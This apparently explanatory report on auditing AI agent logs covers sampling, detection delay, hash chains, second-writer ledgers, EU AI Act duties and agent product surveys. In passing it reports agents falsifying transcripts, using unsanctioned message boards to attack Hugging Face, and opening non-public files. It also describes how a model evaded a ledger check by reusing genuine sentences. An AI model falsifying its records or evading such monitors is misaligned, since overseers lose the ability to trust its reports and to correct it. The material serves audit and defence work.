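Reading a random sample is the simplest way to look for faults that nobody anticipated. If a share *p* of all runs contains a fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs include no faulty ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% of runs are faulty, an auditor has to read 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault.

That assumes the reader never misses a fault. If the reader notices only half of them, the sample has to be about twice as large:

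| Share of runs with a fault | Runs to read if the reader misses nothing | Runs to read if the reader misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A model reading the logs could realistically miss half the problems. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark on which off-the-shelf models detected at most 49% of violations in coding and terminal runs. The table also assumes that misses are random, but an employee who doesn't know that order numbers matter will overlook every refund like customer B's, however many runs they read.

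At half an hour per log, one auditor would need about 150 hours, or four working weeks, to read the logs of 299 runs. Finding no faults would support the claim that fewer than 1% of runs have a fault the auditor would recognise, but that could still mean almost 100 faulty runs in 10,000.

Reading the riskiest runs first can save a lot of work. Suppose all the faulty runs are among the tenth of runs that include a refund above $50. One in ten of those runs is then faulty, and reading 29 of them gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one faulty run. However, the auditor learns nothing about the other nine tenths from this sample and can't use its fault rate for the shop as a whole. METR's first 285 transcripts had the same weakness, because OpenAI had chosen them for their signs of intrusion.

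A reasonable plan for the shop would combine the methods. A program checks every run for known problems, such as refunds with mismatched order numbers. A model searches for problems that are harder to define, and a person reads the runs it flags. The person also reads a random sample of the runs that neither flagged, to look for problems that both missed.

### Delay in detection

A log can limit damage only if someone reads it soon enough. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, and the company did not learn of it until August, at least six weeks later. Nobody could act on its records of that run in the meantime, however complete they were.

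In the Hugging Face case, the evidence was available before the attack. The agents wrote on their board in abbreviated but readable English, and working credentials for Hugging Face appeared there on the morning of 10 July. The upload method that set off the main attack followed early the next day. Someone reading the board would have had most of a day to shut it down. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

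The delay depends on how many runs someone reads each day. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 runs a day, and 1% of them contain a wrong refund of $60. An employee who reads 30 randomly chosen runs a day has a 26% chance of seeing a wrong refund on any one day, and needs ten days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By then, the shop will have sent about 100 wrong refunds, worth $6,000. A program that compares the order numbers in every run each evening would find the first ones on the day they were sent.

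Automated searches can move the delay to a later stage, because someone still has to read the results. METR ran searches for large joint projects among the agents, team structures and attempts to evade security checks, but the investigators write that they did not have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis. A company that scans its logs every night needs to decide who will read the results the next morning and who has the authority to stop the agent if the results show something serious.

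## Checking that a log is true and complete

An auditor who traces the refund to customer B relies on the log at every step. If the harness left something out or someone changed the log afterwards, the auditor can read it carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. METR found that agents had partly falsified some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. The recorder computes a digest for each entry from the entry's text and the digest before it:

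*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the function that computes digests, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. With three entries from the refund run and invented, shortened digests, the chain could look like this:

| Entry | Text | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_up_charges` (B) returns orders 5002 and 5003 | *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀, *r*₁) = 7c1e |
| 2 | Employee 14 approves a refund of $60 | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *r*₂) = 04ab |
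| 3 | `issue_refund` (B, $60) succeeds | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *r*₃) = e95d |

Suppose someone later edits entry 1 so that both charges belong to order 5002. The new text no longer produces the digest 7c1e. If they replace that digest too, 04ab no longer matches, and so on down the chain. They could recompute all three digests in well under a second, which would make the log consistent again, but its last digest would no longer be e95d.

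The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else holds a copy of the last digest. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested a chain without such a copy by editing or deleting an entry at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The check caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its digest.

### Keeping digests outside the company

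*Agent Flight Recorder* closes this gap by grouping entries into batches of 100 and reducing each batch to a single digest with a Merkle tree. It computes digests of the entries in pairs, then of those digests in pairs, until one remains. Changing any entry changes the final digest. To prove that the entry about customer B belongs to the batch, the shop needs to show an auditor only that entry and seven digests, so the other 99 entries can stay private.

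The recorder then publishes each batch's digest on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly and that is very hard to rewrite. The published digests also help expose a company that shows two auditors different versions of its log. Each version is consistent, so checking its own chain and tree detected none of the ten test cases. Comparing the versions with the published digests detected all ten.

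The projected cost was $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Someone who has taken over the machine could rewrite entries until the recorder publishes their batch, a window of up to 100 seconds at one entry a second.

*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests write-once storage for internal audits, and a timestamping service or shared public log when both sides have agreed on one. Most companies don't need a blockchain, which is useful mainly in disputes between companies that haven't agreed on anyone to trust. Whichever method a company chooses, it must also keep the log entries themselves, because a digest alone can't show what happened.

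### Signed and append-only logs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of a log on a four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In an append-only log, the software can add entries but not change or delete them, though the database administrator can usually switch this restriction off. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that others can check. It shows which key signed an entry.

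Signing adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested their own software, Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, chained log entries. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and more than 23.1 milliseconds for 1% of calls. A model usually takes at least a second to respond, so users would hardly notice.

A signature doesn't help if an attacker controls the program that holds the key. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker use hidden instructions to run commands on the harness's machine. An attacker who reached the signing key this way could add false entries with valid signatures.

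The scan examined source code and did not measure log quality. A finding does not prove that a break-in occurred. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They acknowledge that they developed the scanner.

### Entries that are false or missing from the start

A hash chain shows that a log hasn't changed since someone wrote it, but not that the log is true or complete. Suppose nobody approved the refund on account B, but the harness wrote entry 2 anyway. The chain would still be valid, because the digests would match the text the harness wrote. It would also be valid if the harness had never written entry 1.

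In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a log can be false even when its hash chain is valid. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and then altered its harness to write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that all tests had passed. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

They also examined 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, OpenHands and LangChain's deepagents, and found that none let an outsider check the log without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 kept nothing designed for the purpose.

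Language models did this review by reading the source code and quoting the lines behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found none that met the standard. People checked a sample of the wider review, but none of the verdicts on this question. The review covered only software with public source code, which excluded Claude Code.

Logs can also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent and found that its logs omitted tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per response. If the model sends several, or includes an unsupported argument, SWE-agent rejects the response and asks for another. It doesn't save the rejected response or record the rejection.

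In these runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the logs. SWE-agent had rejected at least 35 of them, so those calls never ran. The logs therefore omitted some actions the model attempted, but probably none that it carried out.

An attempted action can still be important evidence. Suppose the refund agent had requested refunds on all three accounts at once before looking up any charges. This would strongly suggest that it had assumed from the task that every account had a duplicate charge. A harness like SWE-agent would have rejected and discarded the response, so the log would begin with an orderly lookup of account A.

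The problem was less common with other models and in other software. SWE-agent's logs were misleading in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dai and colleagues found 33 logs that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered logs from five agents. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent and two from aider, which had not saved its summary of an earlier conversation.

If a log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't use it to check a rule that every refund needs approval. Nian and colleagues call the rule undecidable in this case. The auditor should report a gap in the evidence, not compliance.

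### How often readers notice an altered log

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful reading can make up for these weaknesses. Five coding agents using Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each of 14 tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents, and six came from an existing set of software problems. Three models then read the logs, the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code.

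Given the log, the readers usually named the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%. With only the final code, none of them did so in more than 17%. But Claude named the fault in 64% of runs from just the test output and the code changes, so it often didn't need the log.

To measure whether readers notice false logs, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. Twenty people also judged the logs, with three people judging each log and the majority deciding the verdict. The last column assumes that 1% of all logs are altered.

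| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 2% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 4% |

Gemini caught more of the altered logs than any other model, but only because it flagged so many logs, altered or not. Claude was the most useful for checking logs, but it still missed half of the alterations.

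The last column is low because clean logs are much more common than altered ones. Among 10,000 logs, 100 would be altered and 9,900 clean. Claude would flag 49 of the altered logs and 495 of the clean ones, so only 49 of its 544 alarms would be right. The auditor would have to investigate all 544 and would still miss the other 51 altered logs.

These figures are rough. Claude's 5% false-alarm rate comes from six alarms on 115 clean logs. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 2%, which would make 17% of its alarms right, or as high as 11%, which would make 4% right. Nobody knows how often people alter real logs, so the 1% is an illustration. If an auditor had good reason to think that half the logs in a small group were altered, about 91% of Claude's alarms on that group would be right.

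Dai and colleagues revised their alterations until a model that saw the original and the copy side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. The test therefore represents carefully hidden changes, and crude forgeries would probably be easier to spot.

The wording of the question also matters. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude only what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented claim, it repeated the claim as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether each log was faithful, it flagged all 14 because they mentioned a test run but contained no output from it. It also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs.

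Asking the models directly whether a log was faithful did not help them detect missing entries. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, compared with 5 of 13 honest logs, which is not a clear difference. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete logs but 11 of 14 honest ones. Missing entries may be harder to notice than claims that don't fit the rest of the log, because a cleanly removed entry can leave no inconsistency behind.

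The models also overestimated how well the log supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label whether each one rested on more than the agent's own words. The share of quotations labelled as having such support exceeded the share that had it by 18 percentage points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. Between 4% (Claude) and 15% (DeepSeek) of the quotations did not appear in the material. If a model cites a log entry as confirmation of the employee's approval, the auditor should open that entry and check who wrote it.

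### Comparing two accounts of one run

An auditor can compare the log with a second record, kept by a separate recorder. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder between the harness and the model, where it captured every prompt and response. It also recorded which processes started and which files changed. It kept this record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness's control.

A program then compares the two accounts:

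1. It splits the harness's log into small units: one piece of text from the model, one tool call's arguments, or one tool result.
2. It looks for each unit from the ledger in the log. If one is missing, the harness omitted it.
3. It looks for each unit from the log in the ledger. If one is missing there, the harness invented or changed it.
4. It ignores text that the harness is supposed to write itself, such as certain error messages.

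The program looks for matching text, so no model has to judge whether two passages mean the same thing. The exceptions in step 4 depend on where a text appears in the log. If they depended on what the text contains, someone could disguise an invented entry by copying the wording of an error message.

In the refund run, the comparison could turn up the following:

| Ledger | Harness's log | Finding |
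|---|---|---|
| The model requests `issue_refund` (B, $60) | The same request | Match |
| The lookup of account B returned orders 5002 and 5003 | The lookup returned order 5002 twice | Changed |
| The model asks whether customer B placed two orders | Nothing | Omitted |
| Nothing | The model reports that customer B complained | Invented |

Each log format needs its own splitting rule, and each rule took 15 to 26 lines of code. The rest of the system took about 230 lines. Recording delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs, mainly because two of the agents rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder saved each new version. Without this repetition, the ledger would take up 1.08 times as much space as the logs.

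When given the ledger as extra reading, the three models named the fault about as often as before. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the ledger helped the models notice alterations.

### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write false logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
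| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5 on three agents, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more agents with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test with 66 alterations and 84 clean logs is the best evidence, because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the results. The comparison reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean logs, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. The rules were also strict enough that when Dai and colleagues compared clean logs with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged all 199.

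The rules need testing before anyone relies on them. In the DeepSeek runs, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs when it used only the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sent the final tool result back to the model, which is harmless. Adding exceptions for this and a few similar cases reduced the false alarms to one. A company with its own log format can expect the same problem at first.

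In the last row, the script written in advance could not read one agent's database format properly, so it would have found 47 of the 56 alterations. Dai and colleagues later corrected how they read the format, and they report both results.

The test had only 84 clean logs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5%. At that rate, if 1% of logs were altered, only about 22% of the program's alarms would be right. But these alarms would be much easier to check than alarms from a model, because each one points to a specific entry and a person can compare both versions.

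Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one invented entry to each of 100 logs without being detected. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same run, and all succeeded because the ledger contained that sentence. In the refund run, such an entry could be a second copy of the message that a refund had succeeded.

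A stricter rule lets each item in the ledger match only one item in the log, with an exception for repeated tool results. It caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, although the model had information about the rule. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from another coding agent, cline. The original rule had passed both.

All of these results come from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and a script made most of the alterations. The comparison has not yet been shown to work on runs that last for hours, where compaction and sub-agents produce many more differences between what the model received and what the harness saved.

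### Actions that bypass the second writer

The second writer can record only what passes through the points it monitors. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee a complete log, because its recorder misses any action that takes another route. Its batch digests would reveal a missing batch, but not an action that was never recorded.

Several kinds of events could escape a second writer like the one in *Hearsay*:

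- **Calls over another connection.** A harness could contact a model or an outside service directly. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues closed every network route except the one through their recorder, and no outside connection succeeded.
- **Changes on other companies' computers.** The ledger would contain the payment company's answer only as the harness passed it on to the model.
- **Human approvals.** An employee's decision on a separate screen is neither model traffic nor a process on the agent's machine. The approval system has to keep its own record.
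- **The last tool result.** If the run ends before the harness sends this result to the model, the ledger never receives its text. One of the two missed alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs was of this kind.
- **Prompts written by the harness.** The comparison doesn't check these in the log, so someone could add a false user instruction there.

A harness could also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them. The record of model traffic then matched the false log. But the second writer had also recorded the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed, and this revealed the change in all 11 altered runs. There were no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

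Exit codes wouldn't help in the same way with a refund, because only the payment company's records show whether the money moved.

*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the recorder on hardware that can prove which program it is executing. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had replaced the recorder with a version that skips certain actions. The proposal is untested, and the recorder would still not capture anything that happens on other machines.

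An unrecorded action is hard to recover later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text, so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. When they removed all the agents' names from the text, the method identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. It works only if someone turned it on before the run, and it can't show whether a payment went out.

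### Who should run the second writer

The company that operates the agent is the obvious choice to check the log, because it controls the machines and already has permission to see the data. Its checks are enough to find faults like SWE-agent's and to catch an agent that tampers with its own log. They do not protect against a company that wants to hide something, because the company could rewrite both accounts.

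At a minimum, the harness must not be able to write to the ledger. Dai and colleagues first had the harness and the recorder share a database account, so the harness could have added false rows, although it never did. They later gave each its own account with separate permissions.

| Who keeps the second account | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another team at the same company | Model traffic, processes and files | The company can rewrite it |
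| The model's provider | Exact prompts and responses | It doesn't see what the tools did |
| An outside auditor | Whatever the company sends through the auditor's recorder | It receives customers' data |
| The service that carries out the action | Real payments or messages | It covers only its own service |

The model's provider may already hold copies of the model calls that an auditor can compare with the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two agents they added later, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls. In the main test they requested the copies within 24 hours, so an auditor who asks months later may find fewer. The provider is also not independent when an AI company tests its own agents on its own models.

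An outside auditor offers more independence, but sending every prompt to another company creates a privacy risk. As a compromise, the company can keep the ledger and give the auditor only its latest digest each day. The auditor can then tell whether the company changed the ledger later, without seeing any customer's data in the meantime. This doesn't reveal entries that were false when the company wrote them.

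Ojewale and colleagues would give similar protection to the log entries that record the approvals and exceptions behind each model release. Otherwise, the team that wanted the release could rewrite them later.

For the refund agent, the shop could have its security team run the recorder and send a daily digest to its outside accountants. If it can't afford a second writer, it should at least keep checking its log against the payment company's list of refunds.

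## Meeting legal duties and judging what products offer

Some companies will soon be legally required to keep logs and let people oversee their agents. The main law is the EU AI Act, which sets these requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but the requirements are still a useful test of its design. A company can meet many of them and still be unable to prove what happened in one run.

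### Which agents the Act covers

The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't mention agents, but it covers software that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An LLM agent fits this easily. The duties below apply only if the system is also high-risk, and Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from a German regulator, describes two ways that can happen:

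- The system is part of a product that an outside body must assess before sale under existing EU law, as with some machinery and medical devices.
- The provider intends the system for a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The list is in Annex III of the Act.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the intended purpose is an important factor in this decision. Two agents with the same loop and similar tools can therefore be classified differently. Most examples in this table come from the European Commission's *Essential Services*; the last two rows apply the same reasoning to cases it doesn't cover.

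| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend whether a person should get unemployment benefits | Yes | It evaluates eligibility, even if a case handler decides |
| Score a person's creditworthiness for a loan | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring |
| Translate applications for benefits | No | It falls in a listed area, but an exception covers narrow procedural tasks |
| Check health insurance claims | No | It doesn't set the price or assess the risk of a new policy |
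| Handle complaints after a loan decision | No | It doesn't assess creditworthiness |
| Refund duplicate charges for a shop | Probably not | No listed purpose seems to cover it |
| Fix ordinary business software | Probably not | No listed purpose seems to cover it |

The refund agent's legal status could change if the shop also used it to decide which customers could pay in instalments, because that might count as credit scoring.

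Adding an approval step doesn't take an agent out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class. *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that human involvement can't change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight can't exempt a system from the class. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

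The duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, though many guides still give the old starting date of 2 August 2026. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for the product route.

### What the Act requires

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

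Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify whether logs must include prompts, tool arguments or approvals.

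*Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

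These measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers. Both rules cover only the logs that the deployer or provider controls, and other laws, particularly on personal data, can change the period. Financial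 institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

The table below shows how the refund agent would fare if it were high-risk. The middle column is based on the original run, which had no approval step and a framework log on default settings.

| Duty | The original refund agent | What would meet the duty better |
|---|---|---|
| Log events that help to identify risks (Article 12) | Doubtful: the log shows three refunds, but no accounts or amounts | Record arguments, results and approvals |
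| Log events that help to identify substantial modifications (Article 12) | Doubtful: the log may not show that someone changed the prompt | Record the exact model, prompt and tool versions |
| Let people notice unexpected behaviour (Article 14) | Fails: the closing message reports three correct refunds | Alert an employee when order numbers differ |
| Keep people aware of over-reliance (Article 14) | Fails: nothing prompts anyone to doubt the agent | Train employees with examples like account B, and test them with harmless copies |
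| Let people override or reverse the output (Article 14) | Fails for refunds, because nobody can act before the money goes | Pause before `issue_refund` |
| Halt in a safe state (Article 14) | Doubtful: a stop after step 3 leaves customer A with a refund and no email | Give the operator a list of finished and unfinished actions |
| Assign competent people (Article 26) | Fails: nobody is in charge of the run | Name an employee who has the time and authority to refuse |
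| Keep logs for six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Depends on the shop's storage settings | Set the period for this agent and try to retrieve an old log |

The duty on over-reliance is the easiest to meet formally. A slide in a training course might be enough to show that employees know about the problem, but it wouldn't show that they refuse bad requests. Most testers in the earlier coding experiment failed to refuse such requests.

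### Logs that can't settle a dispute

Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a software company, and both follow the Act voluntarily. The agent logs the time of every tool call and writes "approved" when an employee allows a refund. The agent has a stop button, the employee has been trained, and both companies keep their logs for six months.

The shop then discovers 100 refunds like customer B's, worth $6,000, and wants the software company to cover the loss. The software company points out that an employee approved every one. The shop says that the approval screen showed only an account and an amount, so the employee couldn't see the mistake. Nobody can check this in the log, because it contains no copy of the screen.

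The shop may also distrust the log, since the software company's own program wrote it. Article 12 requires neither a hash chain nor a second writer. A regulator might still object that a screen without the order numbers hardly allows effective oversight, but that wouldn't recover the missing evidence.

The wording on retention leaves two more gaps. First, if the wrong refund went out on 10 March and the shop deleted the log on 10 September, an annual audit in December would come too late. The shop could avoid this by reading "appropriate to the intended purpose" strictly, because it should probably keep payment logs for at least as long as customers can dispute the payments. Second, the software company may hold the tool calls, the shop the approvals and the model's provider the exact prompts. Each could keep its own records for six months without a shared run number to connect them.

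Evidence of oversight can also be weak. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the professional privacy association IAPP, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence. It recommends showing who reviews the system, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It adds that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy, but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an independent guide, says that employees won't use an override if they have to ask a second team before refusing an action.

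Surapani and colleagues set out aims that are more useful in a dispute than the text of Article 12. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments achieve all three reliably.

### Standards for logs and agent identity

Technical standards could specify what a sufficient log contains, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the duties, cites this delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

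ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned standard for logging in AI systems. A developer's blog post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), reported that no ISO standard on the subject was final in May 2026, and that NIST, the US standards institute, had no equivalent specification. The post is weak evidence of where these standards stand several months later. If a vendor claims to follow ISO/IEC 24970, the buyer should ask which version it means and whether that version is a draft.

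Agreement on principles is broader. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. The report notes that practice is much more mature for some principles than for others, and that no single company in the chain can ensure an agent is reliable and secure. The shop has this problem in the dispute over the $6,000, where both companies could support auditability in principle and still lack a common identifier for the employee, the agent and the payment.

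### What 30 products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The categories in this table can overlap, so its counts don't add up to 30.

| Function | Finding | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
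| Traces | Summary of the reasoning, without detailed tool calls | 6 |
| Monitoring | No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Approval | Command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations, such as editing files or running commands | 3 |
| Approval | Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as logins and payments | 4 |
| Approval | A mode in which the user watches critical actions live | 5 |
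| Stopping | Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| Stopping | Runs autonomously, with no documented way to stop | 4 |

The four products without a documented stop were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop employee might hesitate to stop one refund if doing so also halted all the shop's other agents.

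A default can also depend on how a run starts. HubSpot Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but its agents can work without approval when an event, such as a database change, triggers them. Six of the 30 products could run this way, with nobody involved during the task.

These counts describe the products' documentation. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and looked at demonstrations where they could, but they didn't test whether stop buttons worked. A product may also have a function that its maker never described in public. For many business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell from the documents whether a customer could monitor individual runs. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

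Auditors also may not be able to use a visible trace as a log. The counts don't show how long each product keeps its traces, whether customers can export them, or whether the traces record who approved an action.

Outside records may not fill that gap, because many agents are hard to tell apart from people on the web. Only seven products published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests, which let websites verify where they came from. If the refund agent worked through a payment company's website, a signature like this would help show that the agent, not an employee using the same account, had sent the refund.

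Some entries are already out of date. The Index describes command-line agents as asking before they edit files or run commands. On several paid plans, new Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode instead. A buyer should therefore check the current default in the product itself.

### What 22 interfaces show

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agents from research papers, companies and open-source projects. They identified six features that regulators could require, but their main text doesn't say how many of the agents had each one. Every feature also has a weakness:

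- **Visible plans and actions.** Too little detail makes oversight impossible, and too much overwhelms the user.
- **Interruption and takeover.** The designer has to decide what happens to an action that is already in progress.
- **Watch mode.** The agent requires the user's supervision on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, but the user may not pay attention.
- **Rules set by the user.** The agent may misapply a vague rule, and some rules could switch off its safeguards.
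- **Memory that users can read and edit.** It is of little use if the developer hides it deep in a settings menu.
- **A visible sandbox.** Many products show that the agent is working in an isolated environment, but few show whether the isolation still holds.

Watch mode can also create a problem for auditors. OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent normally take regular screenshots but stop when this mode begins. This protects the user's bank details but could leave the record without images of the payment page, so the log should at least show when the screenshots stopped and resumed.

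Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators start with the features companies have the least reason to build on their own. Developers add visible plans voluntarily because they make a product pleasant to use, but warnings about a failing sandbox do little to attract customers. The same is probably true of copies of approval screens and long retention, which seldom help anyone until there is a dispute.

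### A checklist for buyers and inspectors

A buyer can check most of the following in an afternoon with a test account and a mock payment tool. If the agent doesn't make payments, the same checks work with any other irreversible action it can take.

| Question | Observation that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Does the log cover every payment? | The inspector picks 100 random payments from the payment company's list and finds the run and tool call behind each one |
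| Does the log explain a decision? | For one past refund, it shows the amount, the approver, the time and a copy of the screen |
| Can the approver see the evidence? | In a test with two different order numbers, both appear next to the request |
| Do approvers refuse bad requests? | The company has results from harmless test requests, including how many it showed and how many people refused |
| Does a refusal work? | The approver refuses a test refund without asking another team, and the payment tool receives nothing |
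| Does stopping leave a safe state? | After a stop in mid-run, no new action starts, and the operator gets a list of finished and unfinished ones |
| Can a restart repeat a payment? | The inspector restores a test run to a point before its refund and continues it, and the payment tool still records only one refund |
| Would a changed log be noticed? | The inspector edits an entry in a copy, and the copy no longer matches a digest that someone outside the company holds |
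| Can the company find old logs? | An employee retrieves a complete run from near the end of the retention period |
| Is someone responsible? | The company names the person, states what would make them step in, and shows a record of the last time they did |

If the inspector finds all 100 payments in the first check, the share missing from the log could still be about 3%. With a sample of 20, it could be about 14%.
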